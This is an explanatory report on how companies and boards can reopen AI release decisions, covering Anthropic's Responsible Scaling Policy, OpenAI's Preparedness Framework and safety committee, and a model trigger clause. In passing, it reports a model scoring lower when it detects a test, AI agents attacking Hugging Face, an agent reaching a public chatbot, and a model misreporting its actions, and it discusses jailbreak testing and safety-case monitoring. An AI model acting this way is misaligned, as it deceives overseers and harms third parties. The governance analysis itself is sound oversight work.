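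Anthropic found a judgement-based trigger increasingly hard to apply. Its earlier policy required a written argument about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Comparing two models still takes judgement but is much easier. This trigger is also broader, so the company may write some reports it did not need.

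Companies can also evade an automatic trigger based on a test score by postponing the test, and a model that detects the test may score lower than it could. A reasonable compromise is for the trigger to automatically require a meeting, but let the people at the meeting decide the outcome.

A company can list triggers and still leave itself free to act on other grounds. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows it to pause in circumstances the policy doesn't list. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Because the pause applied to new models, it did not by itself reopen the release of models already in use.

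### Anthropic's timing rules

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and is apparently still the latest. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. The report must also explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks, so every model in public use comes up for review at least twice a year.

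Between reports, Anthropic must analyse an individual model in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The second is when it determines that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. In that case, it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

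The 30 days run from Anthropic's determination, not from the day employees start using the model. If Anthropic took ten weeks to make that determination, the public could wait more than three months for the analysis without Anthropic breaking the rule. Outsiders can check how much time passes between Risk Reports, but they can't see when Anthropic made a determination about an internal model.

Under the look-back clause, the reports revisit past decisions on internal use in light of new information, including decisions made between reports. If the reports must cover the model, the next one also has to discuss how Anthropic made the decision. That report could come seven months after the decision. For example, if Anthropic publishes a report on 1 March with a coverage date of 30 January, and employees start using a new model on 31 January, the next report could come as late as 1 September.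 A separate analysis of the model might appear sooner, but it would not have to address whether the decision was sound.

Read literally, the clause also leaves out any model that employees stop using before the next coverage date, because the reports cover only internal models in use on that date. Such a model could already have influenced its successor's training. A drafter who copies the clause should make it cover every internal model used since the last report.

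thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regards the third version of the policy as a plan of action that depends on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time. That criticism applies less to the dates than to the rest of the policy, because anyone would notice a missing Risk Report.

### Approvals that lapse

A company can go further than scheduled reviews and let an approval lapse when the reasons for it fail. The usual tool is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. If the context changes, the argument no longer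 covers the system. But the approval lapses only if someone notices the change and the company has a rule that such a change ends the approval.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from self-driving cars that attaches measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case. The developer monitors the indicators while the system is in use. When one goes outside its permitted range, software flags the claims that depend on it, and people revise them. For the nerve-agent safeguard, an indicator might be the share of known jailbreaks that succeed in a weekly test, with a limit of 1%. The method works only for assumptions that someone can measure, and it cannot fix an argument that was wrong from the start.

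OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, but each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Even so, its guidelines call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must reportedly start a plan immediately to pause all affected runs.

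By November 2026 OpenAI required every research job that used agents to be linked to an approved safety case. According to Raj, its Control Room software gives each job an ID number and checks that the job is still authorised when it requests output from a model. If a safety case failed, OpenAI could immediately end the authorisation of every job linked to it, though Raj describes it ending only individual jobs after an alert. The requirement covers research, not models that customers use, but a developer could tie customers' access to a safety case in the same way.

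A safety assumption can fail before anyone is hurt, as happened in September when an agent reached a public chatbot. OpenAI now says developers should train frontier models without live internet access. If a safety case relies on that isolation, even one harmless query to an outside website invalidates the case.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases will stop dangerous models. In Westover's view, nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover therefore expects the cases to rest on unprincipled judgements, and expects companies that are under heavy pressure to continue to carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. This is also a serious objection to expiry rules, because a vague argument contains no assumption that can clearly fail. Expiry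 rules are still useful for the parts of a case that people can check, such as whether the model can reach the internet, but the absence of a failed assumption is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### GPT-2's staged release

A developer can also build in review by approving a release in stages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generated text. In February it announced the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

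Releasing the model in stages suited published weights, because OpenAI could not undo a stage but could use what it learned from one to decide on the next. However, the smaller versions could reveal only part of what people might do with the largest, and OpenAI set a date for review without publicly naming the findings that would stop the next stage. In August, two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, which left OpenAI less to gain from holding back the original.

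### A sample trigger clause

A clause for the invented company's release might read:

> The safety committee must meet to reconsider this release within five days if (a) with the released safeguards on, a tester on the committee's list uses one method to get useful answers to at least 5 of 20 nerve-agent questions, and does so again with a second set of 20; (b) the company gives the model access to a tool that the decision record does not list; or (c) 90 days have passed since the committee last approved the release. Under (a), the five days start when the tester reports the result. A repair does not cancel the meeting. If the committee does not vote to continue the release within the five days, the approval lapses. This clause also applies to later versions of the model.

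The second set of questions guards against flukes. Suppose the model gives a useful answer to 5% of the questions whatever method the tester uses. A useless method then has only a 0.26% chance of reaching 5 out of 20. But a tester who tries 100 useless methods has a 23% chance that at least one of them gets there by luck. With the second set, that chance falls below 0.1%, while a method that really works half the time still passes both sets about 99% of the time. (This treats the answers as independent of one another, which is only roughly true.)

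A company might prefer a shorter clause: "Management will promptly reassess the release if material new evidence of significant risk emerges." Management could comply with it without the board ever meeting, because the clause doesn't define "material", "new", "significant" or "reassess". Suppose an outsider reports a jailbreak on Monday. Management decides it is not material because engineers expect to fix it. They do so on Thursday, but on Friday someone gets round the fix by rewording the question. Management says this is a known problem, not new evidence. When the reports continue, a manager argues that the risk is not significant because the answers only repeat what is in textbooks. A month later, management asks the team that built the safeguard for a memo, accepts its conclusion that the release is sound, and calls this a reassessment.

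The longer clause prevents most of this by fixing the test in advance, sending the result to the committee, and ending the approval if the committee does nothing. Management could still try to keep results from the committee by refusing to pay the testers or give them access, so the committee needs its own budget for testing. The clause also covers only the dangers its drafter thought of. For the others, the company could let any two board members call for reconsideration without showing that a listed event has happened.

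## Who can reopen a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI has published a good deal about who can change a release decision but almost nothing about who can require the company to reconsider one. Most of the rules are in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, first issued in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. Under the revised version, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with California and Delaware give the committee stronger powers than the framework does.

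### The advisers and the decision-maker

Before a release, staff give the SAG a Capabilities Report with the test results. If the model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, they add a Safeguards Report, which estimates how much risk of severe harm remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions. It is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

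Management appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The 2023 version had management consult the board about these appointments, but the 2025 version does not mention consultation. Management could therefore decline to reappoint a member who keeps pressing to reopen a popular release.

Under both versions, management can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out its review. This helps in an emergency, because the chief executive can withdraw a model that is causing harm without waiting for the group to meet.

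The SAG does have the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. The framework applies to new models and to significant changes in how people can use an existing one, such as letting customers train it further, if the change means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. When a product team adds a powerful feature to a released model, the SAG can rule that the framework covers the change, and staff must then test the model again. This is the closest the SAG comes to being able to call for reconsideration. It can do this only if someone tells it about the feature, and it can't do so when the model is unchanged and only the evidence about it is new.

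### Urgent review and new evidence

The two versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework differ most in how they handle worrying findings. The 2023 version gave the Preparedness team, the employees who test models for severe risks, the right to request urgent review by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). In the 2025 version, OpenAI replaced the team's name with "we".

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
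|---|---|---|
| Who can ask for urgent review | "the Preparedness team can request a fast track" | "we can request a fast track" |
| If a model proves riskier than expected | OpenAI "will not continue with deployment" until safeguards reduce the risk | OpenAI will "review the sufficiency of our safeguards" |
| What directors receive | A monthly report and other documents, without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and any reports they require |
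| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | No longer a priority |
| The board's power | "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" | The same words |

"We" may mean that any employee can ask for urgent review, or that management decides who can. A named team at least knows that it is responsible. But the status of OpenAI's preparedness team has since become uncertain. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

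The change to the second row of the table matters more. In 2023 OpenAI sorted models into four risk levels and allowed deployment only if a model's risk, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower. Read naturally, the promise not to "continue with deployment" covered a model that was already in use when new evidence raised its score. The 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards before deployment. After deployment, it relies mainly on a promise to check any "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected" and review the safeguards. To OpenAI's credit, that is a low standard of proof, but OpenAI could keep the promise without anyone reconsidering the release.

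If someone found a reliable way around an OpenAI model's safeguard against nerve-agent questions six weeks after the model's release, staff would have to check the report and review the safeguard. Someone could ask for an urgent review, the SAG's chair would coordinate with management on an immediate response, and management would decide what to do. The framework sets no deadline for these steps. If management judged on the first day that the problem was minor, an employee who disagreed could complain that the company had broken its policy, but would have no stated right to have the SAG or the board reconsider the release.

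OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The framework has no similar list of conditions for tightening or ending a release.

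### A second framework and an unfinished rewrite

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its one improvement on the first is that when OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it must record the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". If OpenAI wrote these conditions precisely, it would have a list of triggers for reopening each release decision.

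Under the document, OpenAI has only a limited duty to reassess a model's risks. For models subject to EU law, if OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", it will assess them again and update its report on the model as appropriate. It will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It may skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, although customers may keep using the old one.

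The new document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the rules on who decides, but it does list who may propose changes to its own text, including the SAG, the head of preparedness and the general counsel. OpenAI could easily write a similar list of who may propose reopening a release.

The document also gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of severe risks for EU purposes. The subsidiary is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, so its board might be able to stop a release there, but the document doesn't explicitly give it that power.

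On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connects the rewrite to the July attack by OpenAI's agents and to Astra, a model nearing the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was tightening its standards more broadly as its models became more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

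OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by late November 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity capabilities and linked to the April 2025 framework for the definition. Later that month, OpenAI issued its guidelines for reinforcement learning, but these do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

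The delay leaves a gap in the rules for OpenAI's most dangerous models. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until the company has specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but did not. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards when it needed them, but credits the company with recognising the problem. Those safeguards may still be good, but a director who wanted to reopen Astra's release would have no published standard for that level to compare them with.

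### The board's power to reverse, and the crisis of November 2023

Under OpenAI's framework, management can release a model without the board's approval, and the board can then reverse the decision "where necessary". MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) described this power as a veto, though it is weaker than a requirement for prior approval. Someone has to bring the matter to the directors, who no longer get an automatic monthly report under the 2025 version.

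The framework also does not specify which board it refers to. OpenAI had one main board in April 2025. Since October 2025 it has had two, one for the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and one for the commercial company, OpenAI Group.

The best evidence on whether an OpenAI board can enforce an unpopular decision comes from before any of these rules existed. In November 2023, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They had the legal power to dismiss him, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

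Within three days of the dismissal, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed it too. When Altman returned, D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. No court had overturned the dismissal, and the independent review later accepted that the directors had acted within their authority. The directors lost because the employees they needed to run the company could leave together for Microsoft.

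Employees would have to accept much less if a model were withdrawn than if they lost their chief executive, so a mass resignation over a single release seems unlikely. The 2023 board also gave employees very little explanation, whereas a board that withdraws a model could show them the test results. If the chief executive refused to carry out the withdrawal, the board could dismiss him, but the 2023 board tried that and failed. The board would do better with a narrower way to enforce its decision, such as a standing instruction that engineers follow the safety committee's decisions on whether a model stays available.

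OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework, with the board's right to reverse release decisions, less than four weeks after Altman's return.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The new board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. The committee could only advise. Altman, who makes the final decision on releases as chief executive, was a member and helped write the recommendations.

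In September 2024 the board rebuilt the committee without him. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the committee gained the authority to delay a release. The directors set out its mandate in a written consent dated 15 September 2024. The only public part makes the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security processes for developing and deploying models. That wording left it unclear whether the committee could stop anything, and the board could have changed the mandate by another resolution. The 2025 agreements dealt with both weaknesses.

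### What the agreements with California and Delaware added

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California, where the company is headquartered, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could examine the plan because they supervise charities. They agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain judged that the result was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the original proposal.

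The most detailed commitments are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It lets the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The SSC can do this even when a model has passed every threshold in the company's own rules, so directors do not have to show that management broke a rule.

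This power probably extends to a model already in use, since a committee that can require safety measures in general can presumably require the company to restrict an existing model or switch it off. However, "halting the release" could refer only to a launch, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes the Delaware attorney general's statement as letting the committee stop the release of a new product. OpenAI could settle this by adding the word "withdrawing".

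The memorandum also commits OpenAI to a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over what the commercial company does on safety and security. If the committee doesn't meet, a release that needs its approval has to wait, but a release it can only halt goes ahead. The approval right is therefore the stronger protection before a launch. Once the committee has approved a model and it has launched, only the power to halt helps, and the committee has to meet to use it.

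The memorandum doesn't cover who may call that meeting, how much notice the members must have, how many make a quorum, or how soon they must decide. The written consent of September 2024 may answer some of these questions, but OpenAI had not released it by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain urged the company to. The contract isn't public either. Kolter, as chair, can presumably call the committee together. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's head of safety systems could do so against management's wishes.

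The chair may attend every meeting of the commercial company's board and its committees. He receives everything regularly shared with that board, and any other material it gets about AI safety and security. He can't vote with the commercial directors because he sits only on the Foundation's board.

Kolter's access still depends on what managers tell the commercial company's board. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. Two weeks later, agents attacked Hugging Face. It isn't publicly known whether the SSC heard of the earlier warning signs. If nobody took them to the board, Kolter's right to see its papers would not have helped him. The committee can also demand reports from management, but it has to know what to ask about. OpenAI has since said that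 the committee will oversee the investigation of the attack.

The Foundation could give the committee its own testers, because the memorandum obliges the commercial company to provide staff and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the Foundation and the company disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

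### Whose interests the directors must serve

The memorandum also replaces a public benefit corporation's usual balancing duty with a stricter one. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's commercial directors and the members of the SSC may consider only the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. A director who votes to withdraw a profitable model for safety reasons is therefore well protected against shareholders who complain about the cost.

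The rule applies only to "safety and security" issues, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets the phrase. For example, if a model often misreports what it has done, a safety researcher might call this a sign of misalignment, while a product manager might call it a quality problem. If the product manager's view prevailed, shareholders' interests would count again, and the committee's approval right might not apply.

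Most of the directors also serve on both boards. In September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the commercial company's board. Under the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation must have at least two such directors within a year of the restructuring, which meant by late October 2026. It had not named the second by September. Until it does, a Foundation board that reversed a release would consist almost entirely of people who also oversee the company that made it. (Some of them have outside interests too, which raise separate questions about conflicts.)

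The agreements make the SSC's power harder to remove than an ordinary board resolution would. OpenAI must notify the California attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. A San Francisco court would settle disputes over the memorandum. The attorney general gets no vote on releases under the memorandum, so the state protects the committee's authority but leaves the committee to decide when to use it.

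California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but apparently on other grounds. The state alleges unfair or fraudulent business practices and a public nuisance, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state wants an order requiring the company to test and develop its models safely. The defendants include both the Foundation and the commercial company, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

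### Whether the committee has used its power

In 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever halted a release, which sceptics could take as a sign that it never had. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But a working veto could also leave little public trace, because managers who expect an objection may fix the problem or postpone the launch before the committee orders anything. Confidentiality may also make managers franker with the committee.

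Kolter later gave a fuller answer in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

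Kolter's sworn testimony is good evidence that the committee doesn't simply approve whatever management sends it, although he has an interest in showing that the committee works. The public does not know which two models he meant, what worried the committee, or whether the delays lasted days or months. Management didn't resist the requests, so they don't show what would happen if it did. Kolter described delays, mostly before a final review, and there is no public evidence that the committee has ever reopened the release of a model that customers were already using. That would be a harder test because the company would have to take something away from them.

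### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, then expected in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained how the model had fallen short.

None of the public accounts identifies the body that made the decision. OpenAI discussed the case in November when it described how it manages risk from training to deployment. It said that determinations about a model "may be reviewed" with the SAG and that the SSC oversees the process, but it did not say what either body had done in this case. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had designated would ordinarily make the decision. A manager, not Kolter, explained it, which is consistent with a decision by management. This is weak evidence, because a company would probably let a manager speak for it even if the SSC had insisted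 on the decision. GPT-6.1 Astra cannot be one of the two models in Kolter's testimony, because he testified before the decision.

What the case shows about the system depends on who held the model back. If management did so on its own initiative, the case reflects well on management's standards but doesn't test the committee. If the committee had to order it over management's objections, with a launch only weeks away, the committee's power held in the case that matters most. If the SAG recommended against release and management agreed, the advisory process worked as OpenAI designed it to.

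The California memorandum requires OpenAI's commercial company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and the first report is due around the end of 2026. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in that report when and how the SSC has delayed or halted models.

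## Who can reopen a decision at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the release decision and can change it whenever they both want to. No clause lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a single director or an employee force the company to reopen it. The board can overrule the chief executive and the RSO under Delaware law, but the policy has no equivalent of the OpenAI board's stated right to reverse a decision. The trust can ask for outside experts, replace directors and, in one situation, withhold an approval that management needs.

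### The chief executive and the RSO

The policy's main approval procedure applies to the company's regular Risk Reports. Company specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the RSO then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust.

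Sending directors the internal comments is a good rule, because they can see what the staff objected to as well as what management concluded. The rule doesn't mention the outsiders' comments, so anyone who copies it should add them.

The RSO also approves individual releases where the policy calls for it, checks major contracts against the policy, and makes judgement calls on what the policy means. If a tester argues that new evidence obliges the company to act, the RSO who approved the release also rules on that argument.

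The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. If both must approve a release, either can stop it before launch. After launch, whoever wants to keep the model in use probably has the advantage, because withdrawing it is a new decision. An RSO who now opposes the release may therefore need the chief executive to agree. The policy could avoid this by making each release depend on continuing approval from both.

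The policy also does not specify who appoints and dismisses the RSO. If the chief executive does, they might dismiss an RSO who insists on reopening the decision to release a profitable model.

### When the board and the trust must approve

The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, and either can block it, when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk. Marginal risk is the extra risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already create. For example, if Anthropic's safeguards stop most but not all questions about nerve agents, the company might argue that the remaining danger matters little because the same person could ask a rival's model with weaker safeguards.

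If three companies have equally dangerous models, each can make this argument by pointing to the other two, and all three models stay in use. It therefore makes sense to ask people outside management whether they accept the argument.

This rule is the closest thing in the policy to a power to make Anthropic reconsider a release. Risk Reports cover models already in public use, so if trustees refused to approve a report that relied on marginal risk, they would put those releases in doubt.

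However, the trustees can't demand a report early, and the policy doesn't specify what happens to a model in use if they refuse. Someone also has to decide that the argument plays a "major" role, and the RSO interprets the policy. If its role is smaller, Anthropic needs no extra approval, but it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can use a Risk Report to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

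The board and the trust approve the Risk Report, but the policy doesn't mention their approval for the shorter analysis that Anthropic publishes when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. Management could read this to mean that it may launch the model on a marginal-risk argument and seek approval months later.

### What the trust, directors and staff can ask for

According to Anthropic's change log, the trust gained three rights in April 2026. The company must brief the trustees regularly, arrange an external review of a Risk Report if they ask for one, and get their approval for its choice of reviewers. The briefings cover model training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses, so the trustees should learn of a release before the public does.

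The trustees may still find it hard to judge what they hear. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and its newest appointee as of October, Chris Stubbs, is an astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The right to ask for an external review is valuable because it gives the trustees an expert opinion that management did not write.

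None of these rights obliges anyone to decide again on a release. The people and bodies outside management have these options:

| Who | Nearest thing to a power to call | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Ask for an external review of a Risk Report | Reviewers comment on the report, but nobody has to reconsider the release |
| A single director | Raise the release at a regular board meeting | The other directors need not take it up |
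| An employee | Report a suspected breach of the policy | A release can become dangerous without a breach |
| An external reviewer | Publish a disagreement | Anthropic does not have to respond |

The bylaws determine whether one director could also call a special meeting. An employee who finds a flaw in a released model can tell the RSO, but if nobody has broken the policy, the RSO has no stated duty to reopen the decision. This gap is odd, because Anthropic must share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and one of them may well be the first to notice a flaw that the report missed.

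A small amendment would close most of this gap while leaving the decision with management. Anthropic already promises to arrange an external review when the trust asks. It could also promise that the chief executive and the RSO will reconsider a named release within, say, ten days of a request from the trust, and send the trustees their reasons.

### How external review works

Apart from requests by the trust, Anthropic must arrange an external review only when two conditions hold. First, the Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. Second, the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that the second condition is met, so management can't avoid a review by insisting that its redactions are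 minor. Anthropic says it will work towards regular reviews in other cases, which it calls an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for them.

Reviewers must have significant experience in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and Anthropic stresses that they should know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic says a reviewer's revenue and reputation should not depend "entirely" on the company and others like it. This standard is loose, since a firm that earned nine-tenths of its income from AI developers could meet it.

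Anthropic must give the report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. A review might therefore appear 37 days after the board and the trust get the report. By then the chief executive and the RSO have normally approved the report, and the models it covers have been in use throughout. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later.

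The timing is less clear if the trust asks for a review weeks after receiving the report, because the one-week deadline has already passed and the policy sets no other. Anthropic also has to find reviewers, consult the board about them and get the trust's approval. If the trust expects to need a quick opinion, it would benefit from approving a list of reviewers in advance.

Anthropic may withhold information from reviewers only when the law or the protection of its legal rights requires it. Reviewers must identify the claims they disagree with, give their reasons and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They can criticise Anthropic's conduct in public as long as they don't disclose confidential information. But a review that the trust requests can be private, so outsiders may never learn of a disagreement.

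If the reviewers conclude that a model is too dangerous to remain in use, Anthropic does not have to reply, strengthen its safeguards or approve the report again. It hopes that their judgement will carry weight with the public and its own employees. There is little evidence on how well this works. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic could accept that criticism and leave every model in place. A review that rejected the company's main conclusion would be a better test. Whoever drafts the rules could require the board to vote, in that case, on whether the release should continue.

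### Electing directors as an indirect lever

The trust's greatest power is to elect and remove most of the directors. To use it against a release, the trustees would first have to learn of the problem and agree that it was serious. They could then press for action from the directors they had elected. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors would have to study the evidence, meet with proper notice and vote.

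The trust can remove a director quickly because it holds the only share of the class that elects these directors. Finding a replacement is harder because few people are qualified to sit on the board of a company this size, and fewer would join in the middle of a dispute with its founders. The process could easily take weeks, which is too slow if outsiders are already using a model to plan an attack. The trustees could shorten it by keeping two or three vetted candidates in reserve.

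The trustees might get faster results by threatening to remove directors than by removing them. But directors have their own legal duty to weigh the interests of shareholders and the public, so the trustees can't simply tell them how to vote. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the company's final prospectus limits the trust to appointing directors and giving advice, and leaves strategy to the board.

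The trust can lose its majority on the board when a seat is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven board seats in early October, four of them for directors elected by the trust. One of those four was vacant, which left the trust with three directors, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the holders of preferred shares had elected.

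Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties. If the trust's three directors had voted to withdraw a model and the other three had voted to keep it, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote on a release he had approved. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before its shares began trading, so the rule may have changed. The trust could also have prevented such a tie at any time by filling the vacant seat. Whether the trust controls the board depends on the directors in office as well as the number of seats.

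### How shareholders can change the trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its registration statement and final prospectus describe the rights of the trust and of each class of shares, mainly in the sections on governance and capital stock. These rights affect whether shareholders can stop trustees who try to force the withdrawal of a model.

Before the offering, the charter had no clause that let other shareholders override the trust, according to loops. They could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes of stock agreed. So loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, and presumed that the agreement gave this power to some large majority of shareholders.

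thezvi's reading of the October filing is more specific: the founders and the employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The employees vote through special shares that carry no right to profits and count only on certain matters. They receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The founders hold their controlling share through a company of their own. Each founder has one vote in deciding how to use it, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so Dario Amodei needs at least three other founders for a majority. If no majority forms, the founders' share generally follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders, according to Libnanews.

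If thezvi is right, employees could decide a conflict between the founders and the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, employees defeated the board by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees could side with the founders just by voting, which is easier and less risky. But if they thought the trustees were right about a dangerous model, they could refuse to vote with the founders, who could not overrule the trust without them. Trustees who want a release withdrawn would therefore be wise to explain their reasons to the staff early, which OpenAI's directors did not do.

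The founders lose their advantage if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, after which the company takes back the founders' share without paying for it and the employees' special shares expire. The trust keeps its right to appoint directors if its own share is still in place. This process takes about a year and a half from the day the number of eligible founders falls below three, so it would not help the trustees in a current dispute.

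### The promise Anthropic dropped in February 2026

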